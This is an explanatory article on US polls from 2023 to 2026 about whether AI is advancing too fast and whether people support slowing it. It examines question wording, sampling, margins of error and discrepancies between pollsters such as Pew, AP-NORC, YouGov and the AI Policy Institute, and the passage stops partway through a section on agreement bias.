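# Public support for slowing AI development: what surveys from 2023 to 2026 show

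## How pollsters ask about the speed of AI

Since 2023, polling organisations have repeatedly asked people, mostly in the United States, what they think of how fast companies are developing artificial intelligence (AI). By October 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump pushed back out of concern that China would gain an advantage, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

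Most of the polls find a majority in favor of caution, but the size of that majority is much less clear. Within a few years of each other, pollsters have reported figures from about half of Americans to about four fifths. That gap is too wide to come from chance alone in polls of ordinary size. It could reflect a real shift in opinion, or differences in method, or both, since pollsters ask different questions, offer different answer choices, and choose their respondents differently.

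### Four kinds of question

A pace question is about how fast AI is developing. An invented example is "Is AI developing too fast, too slowly, or at about the right speed?" A respondent can answer "too fast" without supporting any policy to slow AI, just as someone can think house prices are too high without wanting the government to intervene.

A direction question is about what people want to happen next, such as "Should the development of AI slow down, speed up, stop, or carry on as it is?" The wording often doesn't specify who would carry out the change or what would be given up. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov put a question of this kind to 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox reported that 72% favored slowing down and 8% favored speeding up.

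A trade-off question asks people to choose between slower, careful development and fast development, and gives a drawback or a reason for each. It might ask, "Should companies develop AI carefully, even if that takes longer, or quickly, even if that means more mistakes?" The answers depend heavily on which drawbacks the question names. Replacing "even if that takes longer" with "even if China gets there first" makes the careful option much harder to choose.

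In an agree-disagree item, the pollster presents one statement, such as "The government should adopt rules that slow the development of AI", with no opposing statement, and people agree or disagree. Some respondents tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. A few of them would presumably also agree that the government should leave AI alone.

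All four kinds of question use the loose term "AI", so two people who both answer "too fast" may be thinking of quite different technologies. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8% and images and videos with 7%, according to the survey's topline, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which gives the exact question wording and overall percentages.

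### How one person can give three different answers

A hypothetical respondent, Dana, runs a small accounting office. New AI tools reach her staff faster than she can check whether they work, so when asked about the pace of AI development, she answers "too fast". She then disagrees with a statement that Congress should pass a law to slow AI development, because she expects Congress to write the law badly and thinks the largest companies would cope with it better than the small ones she buys from. When asked whether companies should develop AI carefully or quickly, she readily picks "carefully".

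Dana's answers are consistent because they concern different things. In her answer on pace, she compares the speed of AI with how fast her office can adapt. Her answer on the law is about one particular remedy and the people who would administer it. The choice between careful and quick is about how companies should behave, and the question doesn't mention Congress. Many adults share her distrust. In the same Pew survey, 67% had not too much confidence, or none, in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

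In a hypothetical poll of 1,000 people, 640 say AI is moving too fast. Of those, 130 share Dana's objection to a law, and nobody outside the group supports one, so support on the agree-disagree question is 51%. All 640 choose "carefully" on the trade-off question. So do another 150 people who find the present pace about right but see no reason to vote against care, which brings that figure to 79%. The results on the three questions are 51%, 64% and 79%, though nobody has contradicted themselves. This example shows that the kind of question could account for the whole range, but it doesn't show that it does so in real polls.

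### Who answers

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, though the people they select can decline to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew drew the sample for its February 2026 survey. Pew mails invitations to a random sample of households from the postal service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join a standing panel, then selects panel members for each survey. For this one, it invited 5,854 members and 5,119 responded, or 87%. After accounting for households that never replied to the first invitation and members who later dropped out, the response rate was 3%.

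An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often after seeing an advertisement or a website that offers rewards. The polling company Gallup warns that such panels completely leave out some parts of the population, and that it is hard to tell which.

In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to nearly 30,000 adults from three probability-based panels and three opt-in sources, and checked the results against 28 benchmarks such as government statistics on health and work. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 points for the opt-in samples. Much of the extra error seemed to come from people who made little effort to answer truthfully and usually chose "Yes". In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "Yes" to at least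 10 of 16 unrelated questions, against 1% to 2% on the probability panels. High agreement with a statement about AI on an opt-in panel may partly reflect such answers. The opt-in samples did better on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election, where they came within 3 points. The probability panels overestimated turnout by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they attract too many politically engaged people.

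Neither kind of raw sample matches the population, so pollsters weight the responses, counting each respondent as more or less than one person until the sample agrees with known population figures. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 100 of 1,000 respondents, each of those 100 counts as two people and each of the other 900 as about 0.89 of a person. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured. If people who join online panels like new technology more than others of the same age, sex and education do, weighting by those three traits won't remove that difference.

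Pollsters also choose which population their sample should represent. Some poll all adults, some only registered voters, who are older on average, and some only likely voters, a group that depends on the pollster's prediction of who will vote. News reports can blur these groups. Vox attributed the 72% support for slowing down to "American voters", but elsewhere in the same article described the sample as 1,001 Americans.

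### What the list of answers does

In February 2026, Pew asked about the pace of AI, and 63% of respondents answered "too quickly", 2% "too slowly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 16% "not sure". Excluding the unsure raises "too quickly" to 75%. If Pew had not offered "at about the right pace", and the people who chose it had split evenly between "too quickly" and "too slowly", the share answering "too quickly" would have been about 72%. A journalist could defend reporting any of these figures as the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast.

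Experiments suggest that many people who answer "don't know" would choose a moderate answer if that option weren't offered. Pew Research Center, in *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023), asked Americans how much confidence they had in Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and gave half of the sample the option of saying they had never heard of him. That option cut "some confidence" by 14 points and "not too much confidence" by 17, but barely changed "a lot" and "none at all". In Australia, a "not sure" option reduced the share who rated Chinese universities as average from 47% to 33%.

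If questions about pace behave in the same way, a "not sure" option should draw people mostly from "about right" and much less from "too fast". In the poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that the Los Angeles Times reported, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", which leaves almost nobody unsure. Its "too fast" share is within a point of Pew's and its "about right" share is 8 points higher, which fits this pattern. But the comparison is weak evidence because different pollsters ran the two polls seven months apart.

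Support can look higher when a question offers neither a middle answer nor "don't know". The political scientists Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered "don't know" to a random half. Average support among everyone asked was 67.3% without that option and 58.8% with it, and three of the eight policies had majority support only without it. Respondents who weren't offered "don't know" could skip questions, but did so only 10 times in 19,240 chances. Among people who took a side, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one point on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

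### How much chance can explain

The margin of error is the range within which a result would vary by chance in 95 of 100 samples of the same kind. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard deviation of the result across repeated samples, and in a normal distribution 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the root is √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or about 3 points either way. The margin is largest at 50% and shrinks towards the extremes; for a result of 80% it is 2.5 points. Because n sits under a square root, a pollster must interview four times as many people to halve the margin. It also grows quickly for subgroups. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling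 Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), an explainer from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, gives 6.9 points for a group of 200.

Weighting usually widens the margin of error. In the sample where 100 young adults count double, their answers make up a fifth of the result, so chance differences in who responded matter more than they would if 200 had answered. A common approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 1,111, or 900, so the weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 900, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.3 points. Real weights vary more than this. For Pew's 5,119 respondents, the unweighted formula gives a margin of about 1.4 points, but Pew reports 1.6, the margin for a simple random sample of roughly 3,750 people.

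The formula does not work for opt-in panels because their respondents are not chosen at random. AAPOR holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to these panels, and the pollster Langer (2026) reminded the association's conference that its own guidance calls such a margin "misleading". Pollsters who publish one anyway rely on a model of how repeated samples from the panel would vary. Even a sound margin covers only random variation, not bias. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) gives the example of a poll with a margin of 3 points and a bias of 10, which will usually land between 7 and 13 points above the truth.

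Election results make it possible to measure a poll's total error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the historical margin of error at 6 to 7 points, about double the 3 points that pollsters usually report. Polls on how many Americans want slower AI cannot be checked this way, and a gap of a few points between two pollsters deserves little weight.

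### What a stable majority could mean

Calling the preference for slower AI stable could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Testing whether support for slowing AI stays the same over time requires one pollster to ask the same question of the same population at different dates. Even then, small changes are hard to interpret. If two polls of 1,000 people find 64% and then 60% support, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points before any weighting, so the fall could be chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking at a run of polls, because a gradual movement across many can be good evidence of a trend even when no single change is.

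"Stable" support could also mean that different pollsters find the same share. A lasting difference between pollsters that comes from their methods and not from opinion is called a house effect. Two organisations might report shares 8 points apart for three years with neither share changing, so that support is stable over time but not across pollsters.

A third claim is that support stays above 50% under every reasonable wording. This holds for Dana and the other 999 respondents, whose support is 51%, 64% or 79% depending on the wording, although none of these figures is the single correct level of support. The claim gives little information about the size of the majority, but one fair question with 45% support would refute it. The result can also depend on whether the total includes unsure respondents, which is how some policies lost their majorities in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment.

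Last, the claim could be that the same people hold the same view from one interview to the next. Overall percentages cannot establish this. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people say "too fast" in spring and 600 say so again in autumn, but only 450 are in both groups. The share is the same, but 300 people have changed their answer. Some of these changes would come from people who never had a view and picked an answer because the form required one. One participant who gave such an answer told Elkjær and Wlezien to treat it as "forced and therefore invalid". Finding out how many people are in that position requires interviewing the same respondents again.

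## Surveys asking whether AI is moving too fast

Pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI in at least five national polls between January and September 2026. In each poll, a majority of 59% to 71% answered "too fast" or "too quickly". Two of the polls used probability samples of all adults.

### Pew in February

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. When asked "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing...", 63% chose "too quickly", 2% "too slowly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 16% "not sure". Pew varied whether "too quickly" or "too slowly" came first, to avoid favouring either, and kept the other two answers at the end.

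At least 13 of the 16 points who were unsure came from people who had heard or read something about AI, since only 3% of respondents in the same survey had heard or read nothing at all about it. The speed of AI also doesn't seem to be an unusually hard subject, because roughly one adult in six is unsure on other questions about AI. When Pew asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years, 13% were unsure about the impact on society and 19% about the impact on themselves, and 16% were unsure whether AI would make their personal information more or less secure.

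In Pew's topline, the question about pace comes directly after two about AI's impact. On the first of those, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. If respondents saw the questions in that order, some who had just predicted harm may have answered "too quickly" to be consistent. The published results don't show whether this happened or how large the effect was.

Pew's report on the survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), describes the 63% as "roughly two-thirds". That is a little generous, since Pew's margin of error of 1.6 points puts the plausible range at about 61% to 65%. Some of the people who think AI is advancing too quickly use it themselves. The report finds that 49% of adults now use chatbots, and since 49% and 63% add up to 112%, at least 12% of adults must be in both groups. The true overlap is probably a good deal larger.

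### AP-NORC in September

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey in which 64% of adults thought AI technology in the U.S. was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and "a quarter" at about the right pace. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based panel, online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September.

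The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times gives 27% for the last group. With that figure, the three answers add up to 99%, which leaves 1% for rounding and for people who skipped the question. An exact 25% would leave 3%. "A quarter" is most likely a loose description of 27%, so 27% is the better figure to use.

The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people has a margin of error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of that size. Weighting and the panel's design reduced its precision to about that of a simple random sample of 1,140 people. Pew's poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 3,750.

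In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. At least 16% of adults consider human control highly important but did not say that AI is moving too fast, since only 64% gave that answer. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that she has concerns about AI but not about its pace. She thinks people will overuse it and that it can make them lazy and less connected to other people, but she expects any new technology to gather speed, and "the speed doesn't really bother me".

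### What the match between Pew and AP-NORC is worth

Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% look like the same result. To see how much chance could have moved them, one combines the two margins. Random errors in separate polls are independent, so their squares add:

margin on the difference = √(1.6² + 2.9²) = √10.97 ≈ 3.3 points

A one-point gap is well within that margin. But even if the two questions had been identical, the true difference could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4. Opinion might well have moved a few points between February and September without these two polls showing it.

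The larger reason to doubt the match between the pollsters' results is that their questions weren't identical. Excluding the 16% who told Pew they were "not sure" raises its share for "too quickly" to 75% and widens the gap between the pollsters from 1 point to 10 or 11, so the match depends partly on the answer options offered.

Dropping Pew's unsure respondents assumes that, if pressed, they would have divided as everyone else did. Pew's results would then have been 75% too quickly, 23% about right and 2% too slowly. If all the unsure respondents had instead chosen "about right", the results would have been 63%, 35% and 2%. Neither assumption reproduces AP-NORC's actual figures of 64%, 27% and 8%.

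The 8% who said "too slowly" in AP-NORC's poll are hard to explain as people who would have said they were unsure in Pew's. Moving only Pew's unsure respondents to match AP-NORC's result would add 1 point to "too quickly", 8 to the middle answer and 6 to "too slowly". That would mean 40% of the undecided who took a side wanted faster progress, compared with barely 2% of the people who already had an opinion. The six-point gap on "too slowly" is also too large to be chance, since its margin of error is only about 1.6 points (margins shrink for answers that few people give). The polls therefore clearly disagree on "too slowly", the least common answer, although they agree on "too quickly", the most common one.

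Some other difference must be responsible. Opinion may have become more divided over the summer, with more people impatient for AI and more people alarmed by it. Or the mention of the U.S. in AP-NORC's question may have reminded respondents of competition with other countries, which is a reason to want faster development. In either case, the similarity between 63% and 64% is partly luck. The two polls support the conclusion that a clear majority of adults gave this answer in 2026, but not that opinion stayed the same between February and September.

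### Fox News and the "use" of AI

Fox News polled 1,005 registered voters from 23 to 26 January, a month before Pew, and asked about the *use* of AI in the United States. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, and FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* report that 59% felt it was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly. Fox News (2026) rounds the first two figures to 6 in 10 and 3 in 10. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, gives the second as "one in three", which is closer.

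Draeger also wrote that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast "for the government to properly regulate it", which combines answers to two separate Fox questions. Fox found that 59% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it, but a voter could hold either view without the other.

The sample is sound for a survey of this kind. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey jointly, and Fox News says they drew telephone numbers at random from a national file of registered voters. Live interviewers reached 645 people on cellphones and 106 on landlines, and another 254 answered online after receiving a text message. The margin of error is 3 percentage points.

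Fox's share for "too quickly" is 4 points lower than Pew's, a gap near the limit of what chance could produce given the combined margin of error of 3.4 points. The shares for the middle answer differ much more, at 33% and 19%. Age is an unlikely explanation for Fox's lower "too quickly" share. Fox polled registered voters, who are older than adults in general, but voters aged 65 and over in its poll were more likely than those under 30 to say "too quickly", so an older sample should have raised the share.

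The difference in wording is a more plausible explanation. A voter might think that schools and offices are adopting chatbots at a sensible rate but still feel uneasy about how quickly companies are making the underlying systems more powerful. That voter could tell Fox "about the right pace" and tell Pew "too quickly". However, the lack of a "not sure" option in Fox's poll could explain the gap equally well. If all of Pew's unsure respondents had chosen the middle option, Pew's results would have been 63%, 35% and 2%, each within 4 points of Fox's. Pew's own experiments with "don't know" options also point in this direction. Because the polls differed in both wording and answer options, their separate effects can't be determined, and the wording may have had no effect.

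Personal experience of harm does not explain much of the Fox result. Only 20% of voters said AI had harmed them, while 26% said it had helped and 53% said it had not made much difference to their lives. So at least 39% of voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly without saying it had harmed them.

### Two YouGov polls three weeks apart

YouGov, which polls weekly for *The Economist*, asked about the pace of AI twice in the spring of 2026. From 9 to 11 May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" In response, 71% said too fast, 27% at the right pace and 2% too slowly. From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" This time 65% said too quickly, 22% about the right pace and 1% too slowly, while 12% said they didn't know.

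Read as a trend, this is a six-point fall in three weeks. Each poll has a stated margin of 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9. The fall exceeds it. (The calculation takes the stated margins at face value, although YouGov (2026) says that it selects respondents for these polls from its opt-in panel.)

The two polls don't show that concern fell, because the later question offered a "don't know" option and the early May question did not. Without the 12% who chose that option, the later result becomes 74% too quickly, 25% about right and 1% too slowly. The six-point fall then becomes a three-point rise, which is within the margin of error. YouGov's article on the later poll mentions the 71% as the answer to "a similar question" and doesn't describe a decline.

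The "don't know" option seems to have drawn people from both of the main answers. "Too fast" was 6 points lower in the later poll, and the middle answer, "about right", was 5 points lower. Relative to its size, the middle answer lost more, about a fifth of its share against a twelfth for "too fast". This only partly supports the idea that a "not sure" option draws people mainly from the middle rather than from the firm answers, and a chance error of a few points in either poll could change the comparison.

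The later question also opens differently. It asks "Too quickly or too slowly?", so people saw the middle option only when they reached the answers, which may have made "about the right pace" a little less popular. The order of questions changed too. In early May, the pace question was the first about AI and came after several questions on immigration and other political subjects. In the later poll, it followed a question on whether AI thinks and reasons better or worse than humans, to which 43% answered "worse". People who had just judged AI to be inferior might have felt slightly less alarmed by its speed. Because YouGov changed all of these things together, it is only clear that the answers changed when the question did, which could have happened without a change of opinion.

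The later YouGov poll is the closest another pollster came to repeating Pew's question. Both used the verb "advancing" and offered an answer for people without a view. In the YouGov poll, 65% said too quickly, 22% about right and 1% too slowly, and 12% were unsure. Pew's figures were 63%, 19%, 2% and 16%. No answer differs by more than 4 percentage points, even though Pew surveyed a probability sample of all adults in February and YouGov surveyed citizens from an opt-in panel more than three months later. Pew's earlier work on benchmarks gave good reason to expect larger errors from opt-in samples, and one agreement doesn't overturn it. Still, when YouGov used nearly the same question as Pew, its result was closer to Pew's than to its own from three weeks earlier.

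### The five results side by side

The last column of the table leaves out everyone who was unsure or gave no answer.

| Poll (all 2026) | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose one of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
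| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | none | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Leaving out unsure respondents, which is meant to put polls that offered that option on the same footing as those that didn't, widens the range of results. The published shares for "too fast" span 12 points, from 59% to 71%, while the recalculated shares span 15, from 60% to 75%. The recalculation assumes that unsure people lean the same way as everyone else, and the Fox and AP-NORC results suggest that many of them don't. The published shares are therefore better for comparing these polls, as long as readers keep in mind which answer options each pollster offered.

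The three polls without a "not sure" option still gave different results. YouGov's 71% in early May is 12 points above Fox's 59% and 7 above AP-NORC's 64%, with combined margins of error of about 4.6 and 4.5 points. The gap with Fox could come from a change of opinion between January and May, from the wording ("use" in one question, "advancing" in the other), or from the difference between answering an interviewer and answering online. AP-NORC's lower figure came months after YouGov's, so if changing opinion explains both gaps, concern must have risen steeply in the spring and fallen back by September. That seems unlikely, because YouGov and Pew, asking in similar ways, got similar answers in February and at the end of May.

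The polls divide differently on "too slow", which 6% of respondents chose in the Fox poll and 8% in the AP-NORC poll, compared with 1% or 2% in the other three. The type of sample doesn't explain the gap, because Pew also used a probability sample. The Fox and AP-NORC questions both referred specifically to AI in the United States, and both polls included some telephone interviews. The reference to the country is the likelier cause, since Pew also conducted some interviews by telephone, but testing this would require a poll that asked the question with and without that reference. Even at 8%, few people wanted AI to move faster. Among respondents who thought the pace was wrong, 97% in the Pew poll and 89% in the AP-NORC poll said it was too fast.

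### Questions that look similar

Ipsos, another polling company, reported a figure in the same range in *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*. It found that 66% of Americans thought AI development was too fast and 76% thought that people just need to keep up with it. These add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents held both views. The article's full headline also says that "AI needs to slow down", which isn't what the 66% said. If Ipsos presented the two views as separate statements to accept or reject, people's tendency to agree with statements may have raised both figures.

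In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how the pace of AI development compared with what people had expected. In response, 51% said it was faster than expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. The question measures whether the pace surprised people, not whether they disapprove of it. An enthusiast could be delighted that AI has moved faster than expected, and a pessimist who predicted the pace could answer "about as fast" and still wish it hadn't happened. The share who said "too fast" in the other polls was higher, at 59% to 71%, which suggests that some Americans object to a pace that didn't surprise them.

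In December 2022, Pew asked a narrower question about health care, publishing the results the following February. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 75% of Americans were more concerned that health care providers would move too fast with AI, before fully understanding the risks for patients, while 23% were more concerned that they would move too slowly and miss opportunities to improve patients' health. The results include no middle answer, and each option came with a reason, so this is closer to a trade-off question than a pace question. It is a useful check on the tiny shares for "too slow" in the table, because almost a quarter chose slowness when asked which error worried them more and told how each could harm patients. Some people who answer "about right" to three-way questions probably also worry more about slowness, but those questions give them no way to show it.

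### Before 2026

The earliest known random-sample results for a general question about the pace of AI are Fox's for registered voters, from January 2026, and Pew's for all adults, from February 2026. Earlier results may exist in polls that attracted less notice. Pew itself probably had not asked the question before, because its topline prints any past results under each question and lists only February 2026 for this one. The same topline gives results back to December 2022 for how much people have heard about AI, and back to August 2024 for confidence in government regulation.

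Pollsters asked about AI throughout those years, but mostly asked questions other than whether it was moving too fast. The 2023 poll behind Vox's figure of 72% asked about direction. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published research on how Americans weigh rules for AI safety against American advancement. The AIMS survey, from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked about pace in 2023, but its respondents came from online panels.

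The pace question has the best samples of any question about the speed of AI, but it is hard to tell from them whether opinion is stable. All of the samples come from a single year, and no two of the five polls used the same wording, not even the two that YouGov ran within a month of each other. Pew is best placed to fix this because it could ask its February question again on the same panel. A second poll with a margin of error of 1.6 points would detect a change of a little over 2 points.

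## Surveys asking whether AI should be slowed down

In 2023 polls, the share of Americans who favored slowing AI ranged from 33% to 82%. About two thirds of that range appeared within a single survey of 1,001 people. The range was much narrower in the 2026 polls that asked about the pace of AI, with 59% to 71% calling it too fast.

### The AI Policy Institute's first poll

The AI Policy Institute announced its launch in August 2023 with the results of its first poll. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July, and the institute put the margin of error at 3.3 points. The press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, showed 72% in favor of slowing AI development and 8% in favor of speeding it up, figures that Vox also reported.

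Daniel Colson founded the institute to campaign for oversight of AI and to show politicians that voters want it. According to the release, the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion". Axios' *Exclusive poll*, the first news story on the results, reported that the institute favors a cautious approach. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list kept by a research group, calls it a pro-caution advocacy organization.

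An institute's advocacy can affect which questions it asks and which answers it puts first, though not how a panel member answers a given question. The release's list of findings includes the 72% figure but omits a less convenient result from the same poll, in which 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. The institute published the full results alongside the release, but people who followed the poll through the news mostly saw the larger number.

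Vox reported that the sample was 73% white, 12% Black and 7% Hispanic. Hispanic people make up about 17% of adults, although part of that gap reflects who votes. The gap probably has little effect on the result. Even if Hispanic support for slowing AI differed from everyone else's by 20 points, raising their share from 7% to 17% would move the total by only 2 points.

### Where the 82% comes from

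TIME reported in 2024 that, in earlier polling by the institute, 82% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% wanted to accelerate it. The difference between 72% and 82% does not show growing support, because both figures date from July 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported 82% and 8% when the poll came out, with the same dates and the same 1,001 voters.

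YouGov had asked those voters several questions about slowing AI. The AI Impacts list gives four of them, and the last column here is 100 minus the percentages for the two sides.

| What voters chose or judged | For slower | Against | Neither or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We should go slowly and deliberately", against "We should speed up development" | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", against developing and deploying it more quickly | 72% | 12% | 16% |
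| "It would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |

This list pairs 82% with 8% and 72% with 12%, so the release may have combined the first figure from one question with the second figure from another. The release has at least one other error, giving the share who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down.

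A voter who thinks that companies already take reasonable care could choose "slowly and deliberately" without wanting them to slow down. The word "deliberately" also makes that answer sound better, and voters saw it after reading a brief argument for each side. TIME and the Washington Examiner both reported the answer as a preference for slowing down. TIME added that voters wanted this because of the risk of a catastrophe, which was the subject of a separate question.

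The same people answered all four questions, so neither timing nor sampling can explain the drop in support from 82% to 49%. At least 33% of these voters chose to go slowly but did not support the legal pause. Opposition rose from 8% to 26% over the first three questions. Between the third and fourth, support fell by 13 points and opposition by one, so the share who took no side grew by 14 points. Voters seem to have hesitated over a legal pause more than they turned against it.

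### Offering "the same pace" as an answer

In March 2023, the research company Public First ran an online survey of 2,052 Americans that included the option of continuing AI development at around the same pace, which both two-way questions in the July poll lacked. According to AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. The remaining 17% chose none of these.

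If Public First had made the 39% who gave the middle answer choose between slower and faster, and all of them had picked slower, its result would have been 72% slower, 11% faster and 17% neither. The institute's poll found 72%, 12% and 16%. Such a close match must be partly luck, because the two polls differed in wording and month and probably in population. If the 39% had split three to one for slower, as the people who wanted a change did, slower would have reached only 62%. Still, the lack of a middle answer in the institute's poll could account for most of the gap between a third and nearly three quarters.

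The difference could also reflect a real change of opinion. Public First's survey came just before an open letter in late March 2023 in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause, and the subject was in the news for months afterwards. But when YouGov asked about a six-month pause in April, June and August, support was 58%, 56% and 58%. A big shift between April and July is therefore unlikely, though opinion could still have jumped in the last days of March.

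*US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023) summarizes that year's polling as showing that most people prefer slowing AI progress to accelerating it. Slowing leads accelerating in all of these polls, but in Public First's, where it leads by three to one, only a third of respondents support it. A question that offers only those two options shows which way people lean, but its results include people who would be content with the current pace.

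### Two kinds of question in one survey

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asked the same people whether AI is moving too fast and whether they wanted it slowed, so the two views can be compared directly. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 U.S. adults between May and July 2023. They recruited respondents through several commercial online panels and balanced the sample to match census figures for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

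Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that, when asked "What do you think about the pace of AI development?", 48.9% of respondents said it was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 18.6% were not sure. Yet 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development".

The gap is 22 points. If both percentages described the same group, at least 22% of adults would support regulation that slows AI without saying that AI is moving too fast.

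But the two percentages don't describe the same group. Pauketat and colleagues counted "too fast" as a share of all respondents, and agreement as a share of those who had an opinion on the statement. If u is the share without an opinion,

support among all respondents = 71.0% × (1 − u)

If 18.6% of people had no opinion on the regulation, the same share as were unsure about the pace, support among everyone would be 57.8% and the gap would shrink from 22 points to 9. The gap would disappear if 31% had no opinion. Alternatively, dropping the unsure from the pace question raises "too fast" to 60.1% and leaves a gap of 11 points. With either adjustment, about half of the apparent difference comes from counting people without an opinion in one figure but not the other.

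### Pausing for six months

Two other AIMS questions allow a firmer comparison because Pauketat and colleagues counted the answers among all respondents. Both repeated a question YouGov had used in April, asking whether people would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". One version opened with the technology leaders' letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69.1% supported the pause. The other opened with the critics' argument that AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits", and 65.9% still supported it.

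The lower figure is 17 points above the 48.9% who said "too fast". So at least 17% of adults supported a pause without saying that AI was moving too fast, and they make up at least a third of everyone who didn't say "too fast". This bound doesn't depend on any guess about missing opinions.

These respondents supported slowing AI without saying it was moving too fast, unlike Dana, the accountant from the earlier example, who thought it was moving too fast but opposed a law to slow it. Many of them may have felt unable to judge how fast AI is moving but still trusted people who work on AI. Both versions of the question, even the critics' version, mentioned that an open letter had called for a pause, so respondents could see that someone with a claim to expertise wanted one. The pace question gave no background information and included "not sure" as an answer.

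Other pollsters got lower support for a pause in the same months. On 3 April YouGov found 69% in favor among 20,810 people who had just read about the letter. Eight days later, in a follow-up with some modified questions, it found 58%. In April the research group Rethink Priorities gave people a message from each side and found 51% in favor and 25% against. The AI Policy Institute's July poll got similar results for a legally enforced pause, with 49% in favor and 25% against. A six-month pause on "some kinds" of development is a milder proposal than a legally enforced one with no stated end, and AIMS respondents had read that technology leaders wanted the six-month pause. The polls don't show how much each of these differences affected support.

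In the AIMS survey, 71.3% of respondents agreed with "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" and 71.0% supported government regulation to slow it, so mentioning the government made almost no difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same respondents had little trust in governments, rating them 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated AI companies only slightly higher, at 3.42, which may be why distrust of government didn't turn them against regulation.

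### How much of the agreement is habit

AIMS also included the statement "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% of respondents agreed with it. Anyone who agreed that they support such regulation should disagree with this statement.

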